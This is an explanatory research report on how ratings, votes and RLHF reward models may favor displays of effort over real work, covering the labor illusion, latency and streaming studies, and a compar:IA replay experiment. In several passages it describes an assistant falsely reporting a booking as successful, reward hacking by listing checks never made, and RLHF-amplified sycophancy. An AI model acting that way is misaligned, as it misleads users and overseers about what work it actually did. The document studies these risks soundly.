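# When user trust metrics reward displays of effort over real work

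## What does it mean for a metric to reward the look of effort?

Companies that build AI assistants tune them partly on user reactions, such as which of two answers users pick, whether they press thumbs-up, and whether they return the next day. Many users cannot check the work behind an answer and may judge it by what they can see of the process. Tuning on their reactions could then reward signs of effort, such as a pause or a confident list of completed steps, instead of the effort itself.

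Suppose a user asks two research assistants the same factual question. The first replies at once. The second shows "Searching 14 sources" for twenty seconds and then gives the same answer, word for word. The user gives the first three stars and the second five stars.

Whether the user has made a mistake depends on whether the second assistant really searched. If it did, it will probably catch errors on other questions that the first would miss, so the extra stars are a reasonable guess about its reliability, even though the search changed nothing this time. If the twenty seconds were only an animation, the user rewarded the appearance of searching. In both cases, the user sees the same screen and the company records the same rating.

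That number is a *user metric*, a figure a company computes from users' reactions, such as ratings, votes, trust scores or continued use. The twenty-second search message is a *display of effort*, meaning anything a user can see that suggests work took place. *Real work* means the steps that affect whether the answer is right or the task is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

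Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) defines trust as the user's willingness to build the system's results into decisions, and trustworthiness as how well the system functions for the task. Researchers following Lee and See, who coined the term "trust calibration", call trust calibrated when the two match. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes the result of too much trust as over-reliance and of too little as under-reliance. A survey's trust score measures only the user's trust, so it can rise because the system got better or because it got better at making an impression. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) warns that effort put into communication about a poorly understood system produces unjustified confidence.

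*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted if changing the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose an engineer quietly disconnects the second research assistant's search but leaves the progress message running. If users still give five stars after many questions, their trust depended on the message.

### How a reaction reaches a system

A rating has an effect only when somebody acts on it. Companies act on ratings in several ways, which differ in who reacts and what those people see.

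The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026) breaks it into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect *preference data*, records of which of two answers a person preferred. They use these records to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores any answer by how much people will probably like it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

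The usual reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training sets the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose raters choose the answer with a visible list of checks 55% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. The best fit gives the list a bonus of about 0.2 points, the natural logarithm of 55/45. The data include the raters' choices but not their reasons, so a bonus for looking careful enters the score in the same way as a bonus for being careful. The winning answer may also be incorrect, since, as Lambert points out,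 the rater still picks one when both are wrong.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers also train models against automatic checkers, such as test suites, which pass or fail an answer regardless of how it looks. But many requests people make of assistants have no such checker.

The raters in classic RLHF are mostly paid annotators with written guidelines, but a company can also use ratings from its own users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that these data are free and that the business wants to please users anyway. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta did this. Users of its chatbot can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand.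 The team assembled a million replies, deliberately raising the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. They then trained versions of a language model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts, and compared the versions on live users. The same method could instead use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the mood of the user's next message, or whether the user returns the following day.

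Some of these loops are fast. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' responses to its model into rewards and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

In a product A/B test, a company gives one group of users version A and another group version B, then keeps the version with the better numbers. This requires no training on user reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the numbers the company looks at: thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. That month OpenAI released an update that its test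 users liked, despite some expert testers' doubts, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an extra training reward, so the same reactions can affect a model both in training and in the decision to release it.

Public leaderboards collect reactions from outside the company. On Arena, the largest such site for chatbots, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In this *blind vote*, the site reveals the models' names only afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count toward the ranking. The site feeds the votes into the Bradley–Terry formula, this time with one score for each model, and can adjust for features of style. Developers also enter unreleased models under codenames, which lets votes influence the version a company ships. Under the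 name LMArena, the organisation told its voters that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release.

The last route does not appear to involve users. Development teams score systems with automated graders, which are either plain code or language models that mark an answer against a written rubric. Anthropic recommends using code where possible and calibrating model graders closely against human experts. Calibration is sensible, but it can also pass the experts' biases on to the grader. If the experts give higher marks to answers that look thorough, a grader tuned to agree with them will do the same, many thousands of times a day.

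### Four links, each of which can break

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, a hospital under pressure to shorten its average stay can send patients home too early, and emergency readmissions then rise.

For displays of effort, the argument runs as follows:

1. People credit displays. Between two equally good answers, they think better of the one that seems to have taken more work.
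2. The credit reaches the metric. It shows up in the ratings, votes or return visits that a company records.
3. Optimization amplifies it. Training or selection on the metric makes displays more common than they were.
4. Real work suffers. The system searches, checks or completes less than it would have under a better target.

The argument holds only if all four are true, so evidence for one of them is not enough, and each could easily be false in a given product.

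Users may not reward displays of effort at all. The labor illusion is the finding that people value a service more when they see work going on, even if the result is identical. This makes it plausible that users would reward such displays, but an impatient user may rate a slow assistant lower.

Users can also give credit for apparent effort without affecting the metric. A paid annotator who compares two finished texts does not see how long either took. Cursor's A/B tests count how often an agent's edit stays in the codebase, which presumably depends much more on the code than on the progress messages. User metrics differ widely in how directly they measure the work, and a star rating given ten seconds after the answer is about the least direct.

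Amplification depends on *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes a system toward high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat it as something developers can adjust. In training, it determines how far the model may drift from its starting point to increase reward. When the system answers, it is the number of drafts the system scores before showing the best one. More pressure can amplify a bias already in the reward, but it does not create one. Other rewards counteract the bias, and a strong enough reward for accuracy may limit a small bias toward displays of effort.

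The displays of effort a metric can encourage also depend on what the optimization can change. Training a language model changes the text it writes, so training can lead to longer reasoning or bolder reports of success, but it cannot add a spinning icon to the screen. Someone on the product team has to add the icon, and an A/B test can then give them a reason to keep it.

A system can look busier without doing less work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes misspecification from reward hacking. A proxy reward, the stand-in used in training, is *misspecified* when it ranks some answers differently from the objective the developers care about. *Reward hacking* is the stronger condition, in which optimizing the proxy lowers true performance. An assistant that learns to list its checks and still makes them has at worst become wordier, whereas one that lists checks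 it has stopped making is reward hacking. Long reasoning is harder to classify because writing out the steps can improve the answer, so a metric that favors it may be rewarding real work.

### Delay, visible reasoning and reports of work

"Display of effort" covers things that differ a lot in what a user could learn from them.

A delay gives users almost no information beyond its length and perhaps a progress message. It may come from computation, a crowded server or a timer that a designer set, and users can't tell which. Lambert remarks that since the rise of reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, a user can take a very quick reply as a sign of a less intelligent model, even though the same user would like the answer sooner. Many products make the wait easier by *streaming*, which means showing the answer piece by piece as the model generates it.

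A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes before its final answer. Companies show it in full, in summary or not at all. A reader can in principle follow the steps and find any mistakes. But the people who most need the answer are often the least able to do that, so they can judge only how long and orderly the text looks. Even careful reading can't establish whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

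Unlike a pause, an agent's report that it ran the tests, read the contract or booked the flight can be false. Williams and colleagues designed a simulated booking assistant whose user sees the conversation but not the tool calls, the commands through which the assistant tries to make the booking. If the booking tool returns an error and the assistant reports success anyway, the user can't tell that the report is false when giving feedback.

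Length falls under all of these, since a longer answer takes more time to arrive and leaves more room for reasoning and claims.

Any of these displays can be honest. A progress bar that follows a search in progress gives the user true and useful information, and an agent that ran the tests ought to mention it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes three tests for such cues: whether the cue reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, whether it leads users to well-calibrated trust, and whether designers are likely to use it truthfully. Some cues fail the first test but are still worth having because they serve another purpose. Streaming, for example, lets people start reading early, regardless of how it affects their opinion of the model. Judging a progress bar or a report of work requires knowing what work was done. The company can log which commands ran,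 but the user giving the star rating can usually see only what is on the screen.

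## Why do people judge quality by effort?

When people can't easily tell how good something is, they often judge it by how hard its maker seems to have worked. Psychologists call this the *effort heuristic*. In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) gave people a poem to judge and told them that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Readers who were told 18 hours rated the poem higher. In a second experiment, people compared two paintings by one artist. Half were told that the first painting had taken several times as long as the second, and the other half were told the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer, so the preference can't have come from the paintings. In the last experiment, people judged a suit of armor, and the supposed effort influenced them more when the armor's quality was hard to make out.

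These results have held up only in part. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments with online participants and found the painting effect again but not the poem effect. A revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. Perhaps a number of hours means little to people until they have another number to compare it with.

Whether people infer quality from effort also depends on what they think good work takes. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed participants either to the idea that good art takes effort or to the idea that it takes talent. Effort raised participants' opinion of a work only when they had been exposed to the first idea.

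Customers also reward companies for effort. In *Giving Firms an "E" for Effort*, Morales (2005) reports three laboratory experiments on firms that put extra effort into making or displaying their products. People were willing to pay these firms more, were more likely to choose their stores and rated them more highly, even when the products were no better. Morales attributes this to gratitude. When people concluded that the firm was trying to persuade them, they no longer felt grateful and stopped rewarding it.

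Gratitude is a different mechanism from the one Kruger and colleagues proposed, in which people use effort to guess at quality. A reader who learns that a poem took 18 hours to write may wrongly guess that it is good, whereas a customer who rewards a firm for trying may know that the product is ordinary.

### The labor illusion

Customers can't see anyone working for them on a website. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested whether a site could still get credit for effort by showing its work. They distinguish *operational transparency*, revealing the operations behind a service, from the labor illusion, the customer's impression that the service is working hard. A travel site that needs fifteen seconds to search the airlines and names each one as it goes can produce both. But customers can get the same impression when the real work took a fraction of that time. The five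 experiments used simulated sites, so the researchers could keep the results identical and change only what people saw before the results appeared.

In the first experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip on a mock travel site. Some got results at once. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds and watched either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of sites and a growing set of fares. Everyone then saw the same flights at the same prices. They rated the service from 1 to 7 on four questions, such as whether it was high quality and what they would pay for it. The average rating was 4.96 with the plain bar and 5.36 with the list and fares, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation.

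Ratings drifted down as the wait grew, and the display did not detectably change that pattern. Buell and Norton had scaled the animation so that everyone saw the same number of sites and fares however long they waited. A longer wait therefore showed people no additional work, and they gave no additional credit for it. A designer who takes the labor illusion as advice to slow a service down has misread it, because the display helped and the wait was needed only to give people time to see it.

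The second experiment asked 118 people to use two rival travel sites, one that gave instant results and one that took 30 or 60 seconds, and choose between them. When the slower site displayed its work during the wait, 62% chose it at 30 seconds and 63% at 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. Buell and Norton conclude that people can prefer to wait. But each group had only about thirty people, so 62% is not reliably more than half. The difference between the two kinds of wait is better supported.

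People might also learn from the list of sites that the service searches many of them. The third experiment (143 people) tested this. Some participants read that the service was about to search 100 sites and saw the list, but weren't shown the search in progress. They then either got their results immediately or waited with a plain progress bar.

| What people saw | Value of the service (1–7) | Sites they thought it had searched |
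|---|---|---|
| Instant results | 4.76 | 19 |
| List of sites, then instant results | 4.97 | 25 |
| 30 seconds with a progress bar | 3.82 | 21 |
| List of sites, then 30 seconds with a progress bar | 4.49 | 53 |
| 30 seconds watching the search | 5.13 | 28 |

People who read the list and then waited believed the service had searched 53 sites, almost twice the estimate of people who watched the search, yet they valued the service less. So the display did not raise the service's perceived value by making people think it had done more work.

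The labor illusion may be more modest than its name suggests. In the same data, the display scored 1.3 points higher than a blank wait but only 0.4 points higher than instant results. Buell and Norton report no test of the smaller difference, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Much of the display's effect was to undo the damage from the wait.

Buell and Norton propose that people who see the search think the site is making an effort for them, feel grateful for that effort, and therefore value the service. They tested this with a path analysis, which estimates how strongly each step predicts the next on a common scale. The display of the search predicted perceived effort (0.23), perceived effort predicted gratitude and related feelings (0.58), and those feelings predicted value (0.68). The direct link from the display to value was negligible once the analysis included perceived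 effort and those feelings.

This fits Morales's account, but it is weaker evidence than the ratings. The researchers assigned people to see the display or not, but they only measured perceived effort and gratitude, in the same questionnaire as value. Someone who liked the service for any reason would probably have rated all three highly. The effort questions also covered how thorough the search was and how much expertise the site had, which is close to asking about quality. The data therefore can't distinguish customers who felt grateful from those who inferred that a thorough site is a good one.

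The fourth experiment varied the amount of work by having the service search either 3 sites or 36. All 116 participants waited 30 seconds. The larger search returned 433 results instead of 15, but the best flight was the same. Participants noticed the difference, guessing about 13 sites for the larger search and 7 for the smaller, but it had no significant effect on how they valued the service. The display again raised their ratings of its value, which averaged 4.89 with the display and 4.46 without it. It also raised satisfaction and people's stated intention to use the service again, which are close to what companies track.

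The amount of work may still make a difference. The display raised the average by about 0.7 points with 36 sites and by about 0.2 with 3 sites, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant on its own. An experiment of this size could miss a real difference between those gains. But people gave no clear extra credit for twelve times as much searching when they saw only a progress bar.

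The flights in these experiments were all decent, but the fifth experiment varied the quality of the result. In it, 280 people tried a mock dating site that claimed to be going through 127 possible matches. Everyone got a match with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but some saw an attractive person in the photo and others an unattractive one. With an attractive photo, people rated the site 4.06 after watching the search for 15 seconds and 3.34 when results were instant, a gap just short of statistical significance. With an unattractive photo, people who watched the search rated the site lower than those who got instant results, at 2.47 after 15 seconds and 2.10 after 30, compared with 3.24.

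The dating site's display also lost its advantage sooner than the travel site's, after 15 seconds instead of about 30. Buell and Norton suspect this is because people are used to travel searches taking a while. They doubt that Google's users would ever be happy to wait 30 seconds.

### When slowness counts against a machine

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found what looks like the opposite of the labor illusion across seven studies with a total of 1,928 participants. In the first two studies, people imagined forecasting students' success or a product's sales and having to consult either a colleague or an algorithm. Some forecasts arrived "immediately" and others "after a long pause". People judged slow forecasts more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when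 they came from an algorithm.

A third study, with 486 people, examined why. About four in five of those asked about a human forecaster said predicting sales was difficult, while about four in five of those asked about an algorithm said it was easy. People thought slow forecasts had taken more effort in both cases, but they rated them as more accurate only when they came from the human forecaster. The human's slow forecasts averaged 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and the quick ones 3.34. The algorithm's slow forecasts averaged 4.69 and its quick ones 4.91, and people's ratings of its effort were unrelated to their ratings of its accuracy.

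The supposed ease of the task therefore explains why an algorithm gets no credit for effort, but not why people judge it more harshly when it is slow. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they leave the question open.

The penalty for slow predictions was small at first and grew with experience. In one study, 236 people rated twelve football predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow. Ratings for the fast version were 0.44 points higher on the first prediction and 0.78 points higher on the last. In another study, 200 people saw an algorithm take either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds to make each prediction. They each picked three predictions and earned a small bonus for every one that came true, and 63.5% of their picks were fast predictions. Americans, who knew less about the English league, relied on speed more than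 British participants did.

If people penalize slowness because they think the task is easy, they should forgive it when the task is hard. Two studies of 100 people each tested this by telling participants that a forecast rested on plenty of information or on almost none. Participants judged slower forecasts more accurate when the forecasting was difficult. But that result pools human and algorithmic forecasters, and speed made no significant difference for algorithms alone. In a supplementary study, however, people rated slow forecasts higher even from an algorithm, provided that its expertise was average.

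Visual tasks also gave a different result. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* tested people making simple visual judgments with an algorithm's advice. When the advice came slowly, people followed a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's. The wait led users to do some of the work themselves, which improved their judgment of the algorithm.

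The conflict with the labor illusion is smaller than it first appears. Efendić and colleagues' participants learned that a forecast came after a long pause but saw nothing of what happened during it. The closest equivalent in Buell and Norton's experiments is the wait with a plain progress bar, which people also disliked. Both sets of experiments suggest that an unexplained delay usually makes people think somewhat less of a machine. Efendić and colleagues did not test whether showing the slow algorithm's search would have prevented this.

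This leads to several predictions about chatbots. A blank pause before a simple sum should make users think less of the answer, since they think sums are easy for a computer. Visible steps should make a pause more acceptable, particularly when the question sounds hard, such as a tax problem involving several countries. Showing the same steps more slowly should not help. Users who know the least about the subject should rely most on these cues.

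Chatbots also differ from a flight search because they can stream the answer itself. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that users more often called an answer incorrect when it appeared all at once than when it streamed. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 70 university students about creative work, provides evidence that AI output can earn credit for effort. Cues such as process videos and records of time spent improved the students' opinion of both AI-generated and human pieces, although most would still pay more for the human ones.

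In the dating experiment, displaying effort did not save the site from a bad result, because anyone can see whether a photograph appeals to them. That finding is less reassuring for chatbots. Many users cannot check the answer, so a display of effort can raise their rating of a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

### When effort is good evidence

Judging quality by effort makes sense when effort tends to improve the result and is hard to fake. Economists and biologists call a cue like this a *costly signal*. It is informative because faking the work would take a careless worker nearly as much effort as doing it, which leaves little reason to pretend.

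A small calculation shows how much depends on the cost of faking. Suppose that half of all assistants check their answers, and that every assistant that checks displays a list of checks. Let f be the share of careless assistants that display such a list too. Then

P(the assistant checked, given that it shows a list) = 1 / (1 + f)

If faking the list is hard and only one careless assistant in ten does it, a user who sees the list can be 91% confident that the checks took place. If all careless assistants fake it, the user's confidence should stay at 50%, where it was before they saw the list. The same habit of trusting the list is good only in the first case.

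Work is hard to fake in an open kitchen because diners can see the cooking. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2017) tested whether this visibility also changes the work. In field and laboratory experiments in food service, they varied whether diners could see the cooks and whether the cooks could see the diners. When both could see each other, diners rated the food about a fifth higher and the kitchen took about a fifth less time. The higher ratings could be another case of the labor illusion, but that wouldn't explain the faster service. Cooks who could see their customers felt more appreciated and were more willing to put in effort.

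That improvement depended on workers knowing whom they were working for. A progress message doesn't improve a search program in the same way, because the program runs the same queries whether or not anyone is watching. Displaying a program's work improves the program only if someone acts on what they see. For example, a user might notice a missing source and complain, or an engineer might read the logs and fix the search.

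Most software displays of effort are also easy to fake. A programmer can write "Searching 14 sources" in a minute, and a language model can generate a claim that it checked its figures in far fewer words than the check would take. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that AI has also broken the link between effort and quality, since a photorealistic image that once took 100 hours of skilled work now takes 10 seconds. If so, even an honest display of effort would be a poor guide to quality. This is probably too strong for research assistants and coding agents, because more searching and testing can still improve their results.

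The risk of exposure can deter firms from faking effort. Buell and Norton thought that staging labor came close to an ethical line, and they warned firms about what would happen if customers noticed. Morales's experiments support the warning, since people stopped rewarding effort once they saw it as persuasion. The risk protects users only if they can discover the faking. Travelers can compare fares across sites, but an assistant's users seldom see the logs they would need to check its work.

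## Do slower answers win better ratings and votes?

A short pause can improve a chatbot's ratings slightly, but little evidence suggests that extra waiting wins votes. Votes depend much more on whether people watch the answer appear piece by piece. The evidence on ratings comes mainly from a laboratory experiment with 240 people, and the evidence on votes comes from a French government website that, for two months, randomly chose how some answers appeared on screen.

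### A pause before the first word

For *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each did three short tasks with the help of GPT-4o, which was then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half got creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school collaboration tool. The others got advice tasks, such as improving a hasty email to a friend who was thinking of leaving marketing to become an artist.

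Each participant waited about 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. The software collected GPT-4o's answer in the background, held it until the time was up, and then streamed it at the same speed for everyone, roughly 1,100 words a minute. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor.

After the third task, participants rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness was highest in the 9-second group, averaging 6.44, compared with 6.19 in the 2-second group. The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group. Delay made no significant difference to ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding, trust or whether the answers met expectations.

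These effects are small. The gain in thoughtfulness is about a third of a standard deviation, and delay accounted for only 3 to 4% of the variation in either rating. They are also fragile. The study tested seven ratings, which raises the chance of a false positive, and the simplest correction is to require a p-value below 0.05 divided by seven, or about 0.007. The thoughtfulness result is right at that threshold (p = 0.007), and the usefulness result misses it (p = 0.028). Tan and colleagues also dropped 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That was reasonable, but removing people after random assignment makes the comparison between groups slightly less reliable.

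Participants sent about as many prompts, and copied and pasted about as often, with 20-second waits as with 2-second ones. The kind of task mattered more. Participants sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks. But they had to finish to earn their fee, so anyone who disliked waiting had little choice but to continue.

Of the 240 participants, 140 said afterwards that they had noticed a delay. They made up about 27% of the 2-second group, 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. Of those who had noticed, 45% said the delay made little or no difference to them. Another 31%, or 43 of the 240 participants, took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, the explanation that news stories about the experiment favored. A smaller group suspected a technical fault, and one participant wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

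Some of the coverage also got the results wrong. Average trust ratings ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across the groups, with no significant differences, yet the web article *8 Shocking Truths About AI Chatbot Speed and User Perception* said that people see stalling chatbots as "more thoughtful and trustworthy". NYU Tandon's own announcement, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, mentions "undue trust in slower systems" only as a possibility.

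The student newspaper WSN (2026) reported that participants rated slower answers as more intelligent despite identical output. However, the questionnaire had no item on intelligence, and the output was not identical. Participants used the same model but wrote their own prompts and got their own replies. With random assignment, differences between the replies should roughly even out across groups, but the study did not test the same text at different speeds.

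The result also seems to conflict with Efendić and colleagues' finding that people think less of an algorithm when its forecasts are slow. In both studies, people had nothing informative to watch while they waited. The difference may be due to the task. Efendić's participants thought forecasting was easy for an algorithm, whereas most people would expect a tactful email about a friend's career to take thought. Tan and colleagues did not vary task difficulty, so this is only a guess.

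### The speed of the text

The speed at which text appears can vary separately from the wait before it. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine they were writing with an AI tool, which added prepared passages to a draft. Some passages appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. Others appeared in deliberately unnatural ways, either backwards from the last character or with the characters in random order. The software paired passages with display styles at random, so differences in the writing should average out.

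The display had a small effect on judgments of quality, although the researchers had expected none. On a scale from −2 to 2, the passages averaged 0.89 at 160 words a minute, 0.96 at 600 and 0.82 at 6,000. Trust did not differ reliably among these three speeds, although people trusted the backwards and random displays less. Six hundred words a minute is somewhat faster than most people read, and participants also found it the most comfortable speed.

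Participants' comments show how easily people mistake an effect of display speed for a quality of the writing. One said the slow version gives "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which led to an assumption that the response was accurate. Another complained that the faster versions often lacked depth, although the passages that person saw had been randomly assigned to different speeds.

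*Worth the Wait?* describes a related experiment by Jin and Gong (2026), in which people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line. Jin and Gong thought this was because people felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

The fastest speed Zhou and colleagues tested was 6,000 words a minute, which displays a hundred-word paragraph in one second, close to showing the text all at once. It scored 0.14 points lower than the best speed on a five-point scale. If speed affected votes as little as that, the people who run leaderboards could probably ignore it.

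### Answers that appear all at once

The French government runs its own blind-vote arena, compar:IA. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The site ranks models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry formula and publishes the data. When the team surveyed people who had requested the data, about a third of the 25 who replied used it mainly to train models. Anything that sways the votes can therefore affect a public ranking and possibly how models are trained.

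Termignon and colleagues expected speed to influence how people judged a model, whatever it wrote. They thought people might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable, and hold slowness against the model. In the records, however, slower answers tended to get better ratings and votes.

In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. Its visitors often send identical prompts, sometimes because they are assigned exercises. When an opening prompt matched one that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random between replaying a stored answer and requesting a new one, which the visitor watched the model write.

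The programmers meant replays to look like fresh answers. Their code split each stored answer into about fifteen pieces and paused for a fifth of a second after each. But a flaw in the server ended the pause early whenever the other model produced text. As a result, the typical replay appeared in full in 0.3 seconds, while the typical fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

*Worth the Wait?* treats this accident as an experiment. Between 16 March and 18 May 2026, 11,699 answers were eligible for the draw, and 65% of them were replays. The test is fair only if the draw did not favor certain visitors or texts. The researchers compared replays with fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt and found that the visitors had similar histories on the site and the replays were only about 1% longer.

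When a replay competed against a fresh answer, it won only 22% of the 474 votes that weren't ties. After adjusting for the prompt and for which two models were competing, the researchers estimate that being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points, give or take about 9. Counting a tie as half a win reduces the estimated drop to 15.9 points.

A replay might lose because the stored text is worse or out of date. The penalty hardly changed when the researchers left out prompts that depend on the date. Across 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms, the same text won an average of 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. These figures need not add up to 100%, because each is a win rate against a mixture of opponents. The wording cannot explain the gap, although the comparison is not purely random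 because every text had to appear fresh before the site could replay it.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a fall from 57% to 29% equals a loss of about 1.2 points of score. That is roughly six times the bonus for the hypothetical list of checks that persuaded 55% of raters.

Voters could add labels to explain their choice, and they picked labels about substance. With the wording held constant, replaying an answer made voters 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. All three figures are relative to the labels on the opposing answer.

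Voters chose the labels when they voted, so someone who already preferred the other answer may have picked a plausible reason without doubting any particular fact. But a company that counted "incorrect" labels would have recorded more errors for the replays than for the same text when it was streamed.

Part of the penalty for a replay came from the contrast with the answer beside it, which was often fresh and still unfolding. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When both answers were fresh, each got a thumbs-up about 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay, so roughly half of the thumbs-up penalty remained when neither answer unfolded. An ordinary chatbot shows one answer at a time, so its users would probably penalize an instant answer less than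 the votes suggest.

The prompts were also unusual, since only repeated ones were eligible for the draw. The ten most common prompts supplied 62% of the eligible answers, and many were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France. A direct test found no reliable trend with answer length, although the estimated penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500. The results may therefore not carry over to long, difficult questions, where users have the most trouble judging the answer.

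This bias is less dangerous than it looks for a company that trains on votes, because a reward model normally receives the text of an answer but not how it was displayed. If the same text wins once and loses once, the reward model learns that voters disagree, and it can't learn to prefer streaming. The leaderboard is more exposed, because a model that happened to get more replays would rank lower for reasons unrelated to its answers. About 12% of the conversations recorded in those two months included an eligible answer, which limits the possible damage.

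### Effort or easier reading

The arena's records can't show why people preferred answers that appeared gradually. Voters may have assumed that text which appeared all at once took little work, a version of the labor illusion. They may also have found gradual text easier to follow and skimmed the text that came as a block. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits either explanation, since the speed that earned the best quality ratings was also the most comfortable to read.

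The extra votes reward something useful if streaming helps people take in an answer. But if voters are guessing at effort, they are rewarding a misleading appearance of work, because the model did the usual work on the stored answer when it first wrote it.

If easier reading were the whole explanation, the penalty should nearly disappear for the shortest answers, because nobody needs help to follow a single word. The 19-point estimate for answers under 300 characters does not settle this. Its margin is about 20 points either way, so it is compatible with no penalty and with a penalty larger than the overall average.

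The researchers propose a better test in which all readers see the same answer, appearing either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst. Half would learn beforehand that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If knowing this weakened the preference for gradual text, readers had probably been inferring effort from the pace. If the preference stayed just as strong, easier reading would be the better explanation.

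### When a streamed answer takes longer

A designer might conclude from the replays that slower answers are better, because watching an answer unfold takes time. Comparing slow answers with fast ones would not settle whether that is true, because hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write.

*Worth the Wait?* uses server congestion to isolate delays that had nothing to do with the visitor's own question. When a provider's servers are busy, its models answer more slowly no matter who is asking. The researchers measured how slow each model was for other visitors on the same day, after adjusting for the length of the answers and of any reasoning. The method is not perfect, since answers on busy days also contained somewhat less reasoning text.

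They applied it to 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh, about 80,000 of which ended in a decisive vote. Slower answers gained no detectable advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling an answer's time runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so a modest loss is possible, but a gain close to the size of the replay penalty is not. This also counts against the idea that voters favor whichever answer finishes last.

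This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who delayed the first word and then streamed every answer at the same speed. On compar:IA, the two answers appear together once both models have begun to write, so visitors can't see that one model started later. They can see when one answer takes longer to finish, but they gave it no detectable credit for that.

The two sets of results are compatible if people value watching an answer unfold but place little or no value on extra time. Tan and colleagues found no further gain in thoughtfulness between 9 and 20 seconds. Buell and Norton found the same pattern with their travel sites.

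Longer waits did make visitors to compar:IA less likely to ask a second question. About 23% asked one, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from very long waits. In the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the share hardly varied after the researchers adjusted for other differences. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was nearly two minutes, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

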